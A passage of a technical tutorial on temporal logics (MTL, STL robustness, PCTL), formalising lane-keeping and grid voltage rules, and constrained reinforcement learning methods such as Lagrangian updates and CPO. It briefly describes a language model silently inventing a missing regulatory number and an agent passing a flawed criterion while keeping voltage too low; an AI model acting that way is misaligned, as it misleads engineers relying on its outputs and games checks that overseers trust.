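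Controller synthesis can be undecidable even for a logic whose satisfiability problem is decidable. Heim and Dimitrova cite proofs that synthesis is undecidable for both MTL and MITL unless the designer limits in advance the clocks the controller may use and the tests it may make on them. Checking one finished run is far easier, because a program only has to evaluate the formula on that run. The undecidability results therefore matter most to a designer who wants to detect contradictory rules or to prove that every possible run obeys them.

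### Distances instead of true and false

In MTL, a robot that passes one centimeter from the MRI room and a robot that stays 10 meters away both satisfy G ¬room. Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 to describe measured quantities directly. STL keeps the time intervals but replaces propositions with conditions of the form f(x) ≥ 0, where f turns a set of measurements x into a number. In one of their examples, the absolute value of a signal must always stay below 6, and after a trigger it must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. Apart from the measurements, the requirement after the trigger has the same structure as "leave within 5 seconds and then stay out for a minute".

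Let d be the robot's distance in meters from the MRI room, negative if the robot is inside. Let c be its distance from the corridor when it is outside, and minus the distance it must travel to get clear when it is inside. The two rules are then G (d ≥ 0) and G (alarm → F[0,5] (c ≥ 0)). A hospital that wants half a meter of clearance from the room would replace d ≥ 0 with d ≥ 0.5.

Measurements also make it possible to calculate *by how much* a trace satisfies or violates a formula. This number is the robustness ρ. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, give a recursive definition, which builds on earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas:

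- ρ(f(x) ≥ 0) at time t is the value of f(x) at t.
- ρ(¬φ) is −ρ(φ).
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) is the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ) is the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).
- ρ(G[a,b] φ) at t is the minimum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) at t is the maximum of ρ(φ) from t + a to t + b.
- ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ) at t is the maximum, over times t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of two numbers: ρ(ψ) at t′, and the minimum of ρ(φ) from t until t′.

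"And" and "always" use the minimum because a single failure violates them, while "or" and "eventually" use the maximum because a single success satisfies them. A trace satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates the formula if its robustness is negative. Donzé and Maler count a single condition as satisfied when its robustness is exactly 0.

### A worked example

Suppose an alarm starts at second 1, so the deadline is second 6.

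| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d (meters from the MRI room) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| c (meters beyond the corridor) | −4.6 | −4.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The robustness of the room rule is the smallest value of d, which is 0.6 at second 5, so the robot obeys the rule with 0.6 meters to spare.

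The deadline rule also requires a robustness value for the alarm. A simple choice is +∞ at the second when an alarm starts and −∞ otherwise. Since "alarm → φ" means "¬alarm ∨ φ", its robustness is the larger of −ρ(alarm) and ρ(φ).

- At second 1, −ρ(alarm) is −∞, so the result is the largest value of c from second 1 to second 6, which is −0.3.
- At every other second, −ρ(alarm) is +∞, so the result is +∞.

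"Always" takes the minimum of these results, so the robustness of the deadline rule is −0.3. The robot violates the rule because it is still 0.3 meters short of being clear at second 6, and the 0.4 at second 7 comes too late to count. The robustness of both rules together is −0.3, the smaller of 0.6 and −0.3.

Donzé and Maler state that any other trace has the same verdict if its measured conditions differ from the original by less than the size of the robustness value at every moment. If the robustness is 0.6 in this run, the robot did not enter the MRI room, even if its position sensor was wrong by up to half a meter. The margin can also cover the time between observations. If the robot's top speed is 1 meter per second and the observations are a second apart, it can move at most half a meter closer to the room and return in time for the next observation, so it stayed at least 0.1 meters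 away throughout.

The guarantee can be weaker than necessary because robustness can be smaller than the real margin, though never larger. For example, the formula (d ≥ 1) ∨ (d ≤ 1) is true whatever the robot does, yet its robustness at d = 1.2 is only 0.2.

The choice of numbers also affects the robustness. If the alarm had values of +1 and −1 instead of +∞ and −∞, a robot that was 4 meters short of clear would get a robustness of −1, because the maximum would be −ρ(alarm). Adding a speed limit would mean taking the minimum of a value in meters and a value in meters per second, so the result would depend on the units. These choices matter more when the robustness is used as a reward in training.

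### Margins in time

Robustness in meters is a poor measure of how close the robot came to missing its deadline. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive within a time window. The first is positive for most of the window, the second has only a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window closes. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same robustness. A slight delay would make the third signal violate the requirement, but its robustness does not reflect this.

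Their remedy is time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the requirement's truth value changes. For a single condition at time t, it is how long the condition keeps its current truth value, counted as positive if the condition is true and negative if it is false. One version measures this time forward from t, and another measures it backward. Minimum and maximum then combine the values as before.

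In the worked example, the robot first counts as clear at second 7, one second after the deadline. The time robustness of F[0,5] (c ≥ 0) at second 1, measured forward in time, is therefore −1 second, so the robot would have met the deadline if it had left the corridor one second sooner. Donzé and Maler also combine the distance and time margins by measuring the time margin when a certain distance is required. If the robot counted as clear only when it was at least 1 meter beyond the corridor, it would first be clear at second 8, and the shortfall would grow to 2 seconds.

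### What STL leaves out

STL cannot add up separate periods of time. A hospital might need such a sum to limit the robot's total time in the corridor to 20 seconds in any minute. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that counts the time steps at which a condition holds and compares the total with a threshold.

Basic STL conditions also use measurements from only one moment. "Within 2 seconds of an alarm, halve your speed" compares the speed at two times, so the designer has to store the speed when the alarm sounds as an additional measurement or extend the language.

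Researchers often use only part of STL. The version that Yüksel and colleagues enforce during training allows one timed operator directly inside another. For example, G[0,55] F[0,5] charging requires a visit to the charger in every 5-second window. The grammar doesn't allow "alarm →" between the two operators, so it excludes the robot's deadline rule. A paper that reports "STL constraints" may therefore cover periodic tasks but not responses to unpredictable events.

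The time intervals in these formulas are also finite, so each formula has a horizon, which is how far into the future we must look to decide whether it holds. G[0,55] (alarm → F[0,5] clear) has a horizon of 60 seconds, so it fits a 60-second episode exactly, but it doesn't check alarms in the last 5 seconds.

### Bounding the chance of a violation

An LTL, MTL or STL formula is true or false of a single trace. When actions have uncertain outcomes, one policy can produce many traces, and some may violate a rule that most obey. The shortcut brings the robot into the MRI room in 10% of runs, so 90% of its traces satisfy G ¬room.

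Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) includes probability thresholds in its formulas. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli give a grammar with two kinds of formula. Path formulas describe a run, using "next", "until" and weak "until". State formulas describe a state and include propositions, their combinations, and formulas of the form P≥q (φ). A state satisfies P≥q (φ) if runs starting there satisfy the path formula φ with probability at least q. This probability depends on the policy, so the policy must be fixed before the formula has a truth value.

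"Always" is a special case of weak "until", so the room rule can be written as P≥0.999 (G ¬room). The shortcut and the long route, which has a 7% risk, both fail this requirement but would pass if the bound were 0.9.

A formula can hold with probability 1 without holding on every trace. Suppose that after an alarm the robot tosses a fair coin each second and leaves the corridor on heads. It could toss tails forever, which would violate F clear, but that trace has probability 0, so P≥1 (F clear) is still true. If the robot must leave within 5 seconds, it has five tosses and meets the deadline with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, which satisfies a bound of 0.95 but not one of 0.99.

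The grammar in *SC2* has no time limits, although other versions of PCTL include an "until" with a maximum number of steps. Nested "next" operators are a poor substitute because each one needs its own probability bound. For example, P≥0.9 (X P≥0.9 (X clear)) guarantees only an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) that the corridor is clear after two steps. A better solution is to include the time left in the state, as automata and clocks do. Missing the deadline then becomes a proposition, *late*, and the rule becomes P≥0.99 (G ¬late).

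Nesting is useful when the designer wants a guarantee that applies afresh at certain moments. With F≤5 for "within 5 steps", the formula

P≥0.999 (G (alarm → P≥0.99 (F≤5 clear)))

requires that, in at least 99.9% of runs, every alarm finds the robot in a state from which it meets the deadline with probability at least 0.99. This differs from a 99% chance of meeting *all* the deadlines. If 100 alarms sound and the robot meets each deadline independently with probability 0.99, it meets all of them only about 37% of the time. A hospital that cares about each emergency separately may want the nested rule, while one that wants a month without a late response needs P≥0.99 (G ¬late), with the run lasting a month.

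As with STL, training methods may support only part of PCTL. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a fragment called continuing PCTL, which allows nested probability bounds but excludes "eventually" and has no "or" between state formulas. The nested alarm rule needs both "eventually" and "or", because "alarm → φ" means "¬alarm or φ". The rule P≥0.99 (G ¬late) fits the fragment once the state includes the time left.

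### Comparing the languages

| Language | Forbidden region | 5-second deadline | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | G ¬room | Only as a number of steps | No | No |
| MTL | G ¬room | G (alarm → F[0,5] clear), and exact times such as [5,5] | Time | No |
| MITL | G ¬room | G (alarm → F[0,5] clear), but no single-point intervals | Time | No |
| STL | G (d ≥ 0) | G (alarm → F[0,5] (c ≥ 0)) | Distance and time | No |
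| PCTL | P≥0.999 (G ¬room) | With a step limit on "until", or with the time left in the state | No | Yes, including nested bounds |

For the delivery robot, MITL is enough to define a violation, but STL is the better choice if the hospital also wants to know how close each run came to one. A designer who also needs a probability can keep the STL formula and require that a run satisfy it with probability at least 0.999. This bound applies to the run as a whole, so a separate guarantee for each alarm still requires nested probability bounds like those of PCTL.

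## Turning sector rules into formulas and checking them

Regulators and grid operators write their rules in prose. A designer who wants a formula has to start from the numbers and definitions they give, whereas someone who invents a rule for a delivery robot can choose any missing detail. A regulation for automated cars and a planning criterion for power grids both contain forbidden regions and deadlines, and both omit details that a formula needs.

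### Automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle within its lane for long periods without driver input. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The regulation first took effect in January 2021 (UN Treaty Collection, *United Nations Regulation No. 157*). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a supplement adopted in June 2025 mainly concerns lane changes and terminology. The figures below come from the 2023 text.

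Up to 60 km/h, a car must keep at least this distance from the vehicle ahead:

d_min = v · t(v)

Here v is the car's own speed and t(v) is a time gap from a table, which rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 50 km/h (13.89 m/s) the time gap is 1.5 seconds, so the distance is 20.8 meters. Designers interpolate between the rows, which gives 1.55 seconds and 23.7 meters at 55 km/h. If *lead* means that there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the clause becomes

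G ((lead ∧ 0 < v ≤ 60 km/h) → gap ≥ v · t(v))

This is a forbidden region in the space of speeds and distances, but it is stricter than the regulation. Suppose another car cuts in 12 meters ahead at 50 km/h. The formula is false at once, although the automated car did nothing wrong. In such cases the regulation only requires the car to restore the distance "at the next available opportunity" and without harsh braking. With *short* for a gap below the minimum, that is a response rule:

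G (short → F[0,τ] ¬short)

The text gives no value for τ. The automated car needs about 9 seconds to open up the missing 8.8 meters if it drives 1 m/s slower than the other car, and about 3 seconds if it drives 3 m/s slower. A designer who picks τ = 5 therefore rules out the gentler response. The formula would also let the automated car tailgate deliberately for up to τ seconds, so the stricter formula still has to apply whenever the automated car closed the gap itself. That requires a definition of who caused a short gap, but the regulation gives only examples, such as a cut-in or a braking vehicle ahead.

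The clause on cut-ins leaves much less open. The car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in at a steady speed, provided that the vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and that the time to collision (TTC) satisfies

TTC > v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. Multiplying both sides by v_rel makes the condition easier to interpret. The gap must exceed the distance that the closing speed covers in 0.35 seconds plus the distance needed to brake that speed away at 6 m/s². For a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is 3.5 + 8.3 = 11.8 meters. The regulation even fixes the moment of measurement, which is when the intruder's front tire crosses a line 0.3 meters beyond the lane marking. The 0.72 seconds refer to the past, whereas the operators G, F and U look forward. Some versions of temporal logic add an operator H for this purpose,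 so that H[0,0.72] visible means "visible throughout the last 0.72 seconds".

### Handing over to the driver

When the system reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk maneuver and comes to a standstill. Four of the clauses translate as follows.

- **Escalation.** Within 4 seconds the warning must become stronger, and it must stay that way until the demand ends: G (demand → F[0,4] (escalated W ended)).
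- **Hazard lights.** If the car comes to a standstill during a demand, the lights must come on within 5 seconds: G (stopped → F[0,5] hazard).
- **Earliest maneuver.** The maneuver may not start in the first 10 seconds, except after a severe failure: G (demand → G[0,10) (maneuver → severe)).
- **Maneuver.** If the driver never takes over, the maneuver must start: G (demand → F (maneuver ∨ takeover)).

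The weak "until" in the first formula handles the case where the driver takes over after 2 seconds, because it is satisfied as soon as *ended* becomes true. The simpler F[0,4] escalated would require the car to escalate its warning even though the driver is already steering.

The 10 seconds set the earliest time the maneuver may start, and the clause sets no deadline for starting it. A car that kept warning an unconscious driver for five minutes would satisfy all four formulas. It would presumably break the general requirement to be free of "unreasonable risks", but that requirement gives no numerical limit.

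For a planned event such as a highway exit, another clause implies a time limit. The demand must come early enough for the maneuver to stop the car before the event. If the car holds a speed of 130 km/h until the maneuver begins, it covers 361 meters in the 10 seconds after the demand. Braking at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation recommends for this maneuver, takes another 9 seconds and 163 meters. The demand must therefore start at least 19 seconds and 524 meters before the exit.

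| Wording | What the formula needs | What the regulation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| "immediately" issue a demand after detecting a failure | A maximum delay, and a test for when the failure occurred | Neither |
| Restore the gap "at the next available opportunity" | A deadline and a definition of an opportunity | Neither |
| Without "harsh braking" | A deceleration limit | None here, but above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency maneuver |
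| "safe following distance" above 60 km/h | A distance | A reference to national traffic rules |
| Complete a lane change "without undue delay" | A deadline | None |
| Driver "available" | A sensor test | At least two signs, such as blinking, each confirmed in the last 30 seconds |

The second missing item in the first row matters as much as the delay. If the clock starts when the car's own software detects the failure, the car cannot violate the clause by detecting it late. The last row shows that regulators can write a usable sensor definition.

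Newer rules leave more of these values to manufacturers. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the draft relied on a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) summarizes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. Designers of these systems can still write formulas, but they will have to justify the values themselves.

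### Voltage recovery after a fault

A short circuit on a power line makes the nearby voltage collapse until protective equipment disconnects the fault. The voltage then usually recovers quickly. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes fault-induced delayed voltage recovery, in which the voltage instead stays far too low for several seconds, generally because air-conditioner motors have stalled.

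WECC, which coordinates reliability for the grid of western North America, sets limits on such episodes in *Transmission System Planning Performance*. The limits apply to planners' simulations rather than to live operation. Let v be the voltage at a bus (a connection point in the grid) as a fraction of its value before the fault. Under clause WR1.3, the voltage must recover to 80% within 20 seconds of the event that started the disturbance:

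G (fault → F[0,20] (cleared ∧ v ≥ 0.8))

Without *cleared*, a voltage reading taken at the very start of the fault, before the collapse, could satisfy the formula.

Clause WR1.4 covers what happens next, for faults that connect a single conductor to the ground. Once the voltage has recovered above 80%, it may not fall below 70% for more than 30 cycles, which is half a second at 60 cycles per second, or below 80% for more than 2 seconds. "Never below 80% for more than 2 seconds" means that every 2-second window contains a moment at 80% or above, so the clause becomes

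G (recovered → G (F[0,0.5] (v ≥ 0.7) ∧ F[0,2] (v ≥ 0.8)))

where *recovered* means that the fault is cleared and v is above 0.8.

The left side of this formula has a problem that Wang (2025), a grid engineer, found by comparing two buses in a simulated fault on a 500-kilovolt line (*Is WR1.4 Working as Intended?*). Voltage at the first bus recovered above 80%, then dipped below it again for more than 2 seconds, which counted as a violation. The second bus did worse, reaching only about 78%, but it passed because the 2-second timer starts only once voltage has recovered above 80%.

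Wang does not discuss WR1.3, which would catch the second bus if it stayed below 80% for 20 seconds. Evaluating both formulas on a few invented traces shows how much of the gap remains.

| Voltage after the fault | WR1.3 | WR1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% after 1 second, and stays there | Pass | Pass |
| Above 80% after 1 second, then 78% for 3 seconds, then above 80% | Pass | Fail |
| 78% for 19 seconds, then above 80% | Pass | Pass |
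| 78% for 25 seconds, then above 80% | Fail | Pass |

The third trace passes both clauses despite 19 seconds of low voltage, while the second fails because of 3 seconds. This difference is partly deliberate, since WECC intends WR1.3 to identify delayed recovery and WR1.4 to describe normal recovery. WECC would have to say whether planners want the third trace to pass. According to meeting minutes from WECC (2025), Wang and another participant took on contacting WECC's standards staff about the criterion.

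### Training a controller on a recovery rule

Much reinforcement learning research on voltage is about keeping it within a fixed band. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) gives the example of solar panels pushing the local voltage too high in strong midday sun, and notes that many safe learning methods suit such problems because they are simple to formulate. When the agent has to restore the voltage after a fault, it also has to meet a deadline.

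Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, trained an agent for that task. It can disconnect customers, which lowers demand and helps the voltage recover. Conventional relays do the same at fixed thresholds but often disconnect more customers than necessary. The study uses a much tighter rule than WECC's. After the fault is cleared, voltages must return to at least 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 of their nominal value within 0.33, 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. In the study's reward, each level is a floor that holds from its deadline until the next one, which in STL is

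G (cleared → (G[0.33,0.5] (v ≥ 0.8) ∧ G[0.5,1.5] (v ≥ 0.9) ∧ G[1.5,∞) (v ≥ 0.95)))

with *cleared* now marking the moment of clearance and v measured against the nominal voltage. The reward also contains a floor of 0.7 for the first 0.33 seconds, which the verbal rule does not mention.

The agent worked in a simulation of a standard test grid with 39 buses and 10 generators. It observed the voltage at four buses and could cut up to 20% of the initial load at each of three buses in every step. Training used nine scenarios, with faults at one of three buses lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The learning method tries random changes to the policy's parameters and moves toward those that earn more reward. The baseline reward charges for voltage shortfalls and disconnected load, and it imposes a penalty of 1,000 if any voltage is still below 0.95 more than 4 seconds after clearance. The new version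 also subtracts a multiple of a barrier term

B = Σ 1 / (V − floor)²

which adds up the contributions of the buses and grows without limit as a voltage approaches its floor.

Vu and colleagues tested both versions on a 0.15-second fault used in training. With the baseline reward, three buses failed to reach 0.9 within half a second, and two of them failed to reach 0.95 within 1.5 seconds. With the barrier term, all four monitored buses recovered on time. The barrier version also did better on a fault at a bus where no training fault had occurred. The study compares the versions on only these two faults and gives no violation rate over a larger set.

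The simulation moves in steps, so a voltage can jump across a floor without landing on it. This undermines the study's argument that the trained system will almost surely never cross a floor because the reward would then become infinitely negative. The floor also jumps from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.33 seconds, which leaves a voltage of 0.75 on the wrong side with a barrier value of only 400. The squared term depends only on the distance from the floor, not on which side the voltage is. With a floor of 0.8, a healthy voltage of 0.9 has a barrier value of 100, while a dangerous 0.6 has a value of 25. The penalty for shortfalls still favors raising a voltage that is too low, which may be why the training worked.

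Vu and colleagues' group had already trained agents on the same floors in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020), and *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds them into the reward of an agent that cuts load in blocks of 10%. None of this work shows how such agents would perform under WECC's criterion, which allows about 60 times as long to reach 80% but also limits later dips.

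### Patterns for common requirements

Escalation within 4 seconds, hazard lights within 5 and recovery within 20 have almost the same form. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett catalogued such recurring forms in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), so that engineers could fill in a tested template instead of writing a formula from scratch. Each pattern, such as "absence" or "response", can apply to the whole run, before an event, after it, or between two events. This choice is called the pattern's scope. Konrad and Cheng added patterns with time limits in *Real-time Specification Patterns* (2005).

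The University of Kaiserslautern's *Bounded Response* entry, for instance, contains a description of the intention, the formula G (φ → F≤τ ψ) with the time limit τ left open, and a sentence expressing the formula in English. In its example, a machine that suspects a malfunction informs the user within 11 time units.

The entry also lists theorems. By transitivity, if φ₁ leads to φ₂ within τ₁ and φ₂ leads to φ₃ within τ₂, then φ₁ leads to φ₃ within τ₁ + τ₂. In the lane-keeping example, if "immediately" means half a second, a driver who does not react gets the stronger warning at most 4.5 seconds after the car detects a failure. Without a value for "immediately", the total delay has no bound, despite the 4-second limit. A second theorem, on combining two responses with "and", needs more care because two responses can each meet their deadline without happening at the same time. If the horn and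 the lights must each come on within 5 seconds, the horn may stop before the lights start.

The engineer still has to choose the scope. "Following … voltage recovery above 80 percent" in WR1.4 is an "after" scope, and Wang's second bus passed because its scope never began. The bus would still pass with a correct template for that scope from a catalogue.

### Reading and writing formulas

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can interpret formal specifications, since supporters often present readability as an advantage. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, call temporal logic a precise language that humans can interpret. The study's 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, saw sets of STL constraints for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. They judged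 whether the constraints would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is about what guessing would achieve if the answers were simply yes or no. Familiarity with formal methods, level of education and whether the specification was in fact valid all had a significant effect on accuracy.

Writing formulas is hard too. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) compared three kinds of task on LTL, and translating English into a formula produced far more evidence of misconceptions than the other two. For example, someone who writes (x U y) ∧ F y has probably mistaken U for the weak "until", because U already implies F y. The formula is still correct, and the study coded only wrong answers, so it may have missed misconceptions like this one. On the other hand, some participants normally work with software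 that checks what a formula means, and they might have made fewer errors with it.

Both results mean that a reviewer's approval of a formula is weak evidence that it is right, but they are not a reason to go back to prose, which people also misread. Software can help by comparing two people's translations of the same clause. If the translations are φ and ψ, a solver searches for a trace that satisfies one but not the other (φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ). This search always ends with an answer when the formulas have no single-point intervals. For the escalation clause, it could return a trace in which the driver takes over after 2 seconds and the car never escalates. People can judge whether the clause allows that trace without reading any logic.

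The same comparison works when a language model writes one of the translations. A model may translate "within 5 seconds" correctly, but it cannot derive a correct number for "at the next available opportunity" because the regulation does not give one. If it fills in 5 seconds anyway, the formula looks the same as one whose number came from the official table. Scoring the model against reference formulas does not reveal this problem if the people who wrote the references also had to guess. It is safer to ask the model to leave each missing number as a named blank, such as τ, and to list the blanks.

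### Learning a missing threshold

Yifru and Baheri propose to learn some of a rule's missing numbers from data. Their method starts with a template (an STL formula whose numbers are unknown) and a small set of runs labeled safe or unsafe. One part of the program searches for threshold values that fit the labels, and another trains a policy to earn reward while obeying the resulting formula. A human expert then labels new runs of that policy, and the cycle repeats.

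The search for thresholds uses Bayesian optimization, which suits cases where each trial is expensive. It keeps a statistical estimate of the error f(p) for every possible setting p of the thresholds, including how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement on the lowest error so far:

EI(p) = E[max(0, f_min − f(p))]

A setting can score well because its predicted error is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. In simulated tests, the learned thresholds were close to the true ones, and the policies performed almost as well as those trained with the true constraints.

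Suppose staff label the delivery robot's runs as safe if they stay at least 0.7 meters from the MRI room and unsafe if they come within 0.4 meters. Any threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 meters fits these labels, and labeling a run at 0.55 meters would halve that range. The threshold depends on the staff's judgment, so it won't account for dangers they overlook.

Yifru and Baheri restrict the method they test to operators without time limits, so it learns only thresholds on measurements and could not find the missing τ for restoring a following distance. Extending it to deadlines would need labeled examples of responses that came too late. Recorded traffic contains many slow recoveries after cut-ins, but a hospital should not delay its robot during real alarms to test a 5-second deadline.

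### When a precise formula is wrong

In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue for formal specifications in robotics. Reward functions and demonstrations provide no guarantees and are clumsy for defining tasks that extend over time. A formula defines such a task concisely, and programs can use it to build or check a controller.

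A formula can make a wrong requirement look precise. WR1.4 has exact percentages and durations, but a bus that never recovers still passes it. An agent trained to satisfy only that clause could keep the voltage at 78% and would pass verification. The experiment by Siu and colleagues suggests that human reviewers might not notice the flaw.

But the flaw in WR1.4 was already there in the English, and translation makes it easier to find. With both clauses as formulas, an engineer can use a solver to run a search that has no equivalent for prose, looking for a trace that satisfies both clauses and still spends more than 10 seconds below 80% after the fault. The solver could return the 19-second trace.

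The search helps only if someone thinks to ask about long periods of low voltage, and it cannot show whether 19 seconds is acceptable. It also does not reveal whether a designer made up a number. If τ = 5 appears in a formula for Regulation 157, anyone who uses the formula in a later proof or test will assume the number comes from the regulation, unless the designer notes beside it that the regulation gives no figure.

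## What constrained reinforcement learning covers and what it misses

A learning agent cannot use a formula such as G ¬room directly, because reinforcement learning works with numbers averaged over many runs. Most research on safe reinforcement learning therefore gives the agent a second number besides the reward, called a cost, and caps its expected total. This cap still allows some runs that violate the formula, and a cost based only on the current state does not account for an alarm that sounded four seconds ago.

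### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained MDP (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a cost on single transitions, exactly like the reward. If cₜ is the cost at step t, the expected cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

and the task is to maximize the expected return J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

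For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 for every second in the MRI room and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the long route earned 60 without risk, and the shortcut earned 80 but led into the room in 10% of runs. Suppose each entry lasts one second, and ignore discounting. If the hospital sets d = 0.05, the best policy takes each route half the time, at random, for an average reward of 70 and an average cost of 0.05. No fixed penalty can single out this policy. Even at a penalty of 200, the two routes tie, so every mixture of them is equally good.

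The coin toss also shows a drawback of any positive risk limit. The robot takes as much risk as the limit allows, even though a risk-free route exists, because doing so earns more reward.

If the MDP is small and the designer knows its transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy. Larger problems need methods that learn from samples, and most of these either are Lagrangian methods or build on constrained policy optimization (CPO).

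### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty but adjusts the weight during training. It maximizes

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and after each round of learning it updates the weight λ, called the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while the cost is below it. The constant α sets the speed.

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 600, and the robot always learns the best policy for the current λ. While it takes the shortcut, its cost exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each update raises λ by 30. After seven updates λ is 210, and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is now 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls to 180 and the robot returns to the shortcut. From then on it alternates between the routes. The average cost over time meets the limit, but every second policy carries twice the permitted risk.

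Real learners change their policies more gradually, but they oscillate too. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. Under a Lagrangian method, the robot roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost down but could also sharply reduce the return.

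### Constrained policy optimization

CPO tries to keep every policy within the limit, including the ones it passes through on the way. It changes the policy in small steps, and before each step it estimates what the change will do to both reward and cost. From the current policy πₖ, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[A(s, a)]

subject to

J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

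The advantage A(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s minus the expected return from following the current policy there, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The trust region is the set of policies for which D is at most δ.

Both expectations use states that the current policy visits, so the program can estimate them from runs it has already collected. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these estimates match the true return and cost in value and gradient at the current policy, so they are accurate for small changes to the policy. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

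Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one update can overshoot:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With the typical settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO.

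In the experiments, CPO worked much better than this bound suggests. It brought the cost close to the limit and held it there in every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. In most of these runs, the limit applied to a stricter cost, which was the original cost plus the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state. This safety margin almost completely offset the approximation errors.

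### Other ways to state the constraint

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. The table lists six of them, where ξ is the limit. The seventh is the same as the last row, except that its limit changes over time.

| Formulation | Condition | Meaning for the MRI room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ξ | The average cost of a run is at most ξ |
| State constraint | Expected total cost, with cₜ = 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere | The average discounted time in the room is at most ξ |
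| Joint chance constraint | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ ξ | At most a share ξ of runs enters the room |
| Expected cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ for every t | At every second, the chance of being in the room is at most ξₜ |
| Total cost with probability one | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 | No run collects a discounted cost above ξ |
| Cost at each step with probability one | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t | With ξ below 1, the robot is never in the room |

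The joint chance constraint is the closest match to P≥0.999 (G ¬room), and the two are identical when ξ is 0.001 and the formula covers one episode. It is hard to optimize directly because whether a run has entered the room is not a sum of per-step costs. Most methods therefore approximate it or assume that the designer knows how the system moves. The popular software libraries mainly implement constraints on expected total cost, along with some methods that constrain total cost with probability one.

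Three invented policies show how much the choice matters. The discounted column uses γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Average seconds in the room | Discounted cost | Runs that enter | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and short: 1 second in 10% of runs, at second 20 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 10% | 1 s |
| Rare and long: 10 seconds in 1% of runs, from second 20 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 1% | 10 s |
| Late: 1 second in every run, at second 500 | 1 | 0.007 | 100% | 1 s |

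The policy that enters the room in every run meets a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost, but the two policies that usually stay out of the room exceed it.

### Averages over runs and starting points

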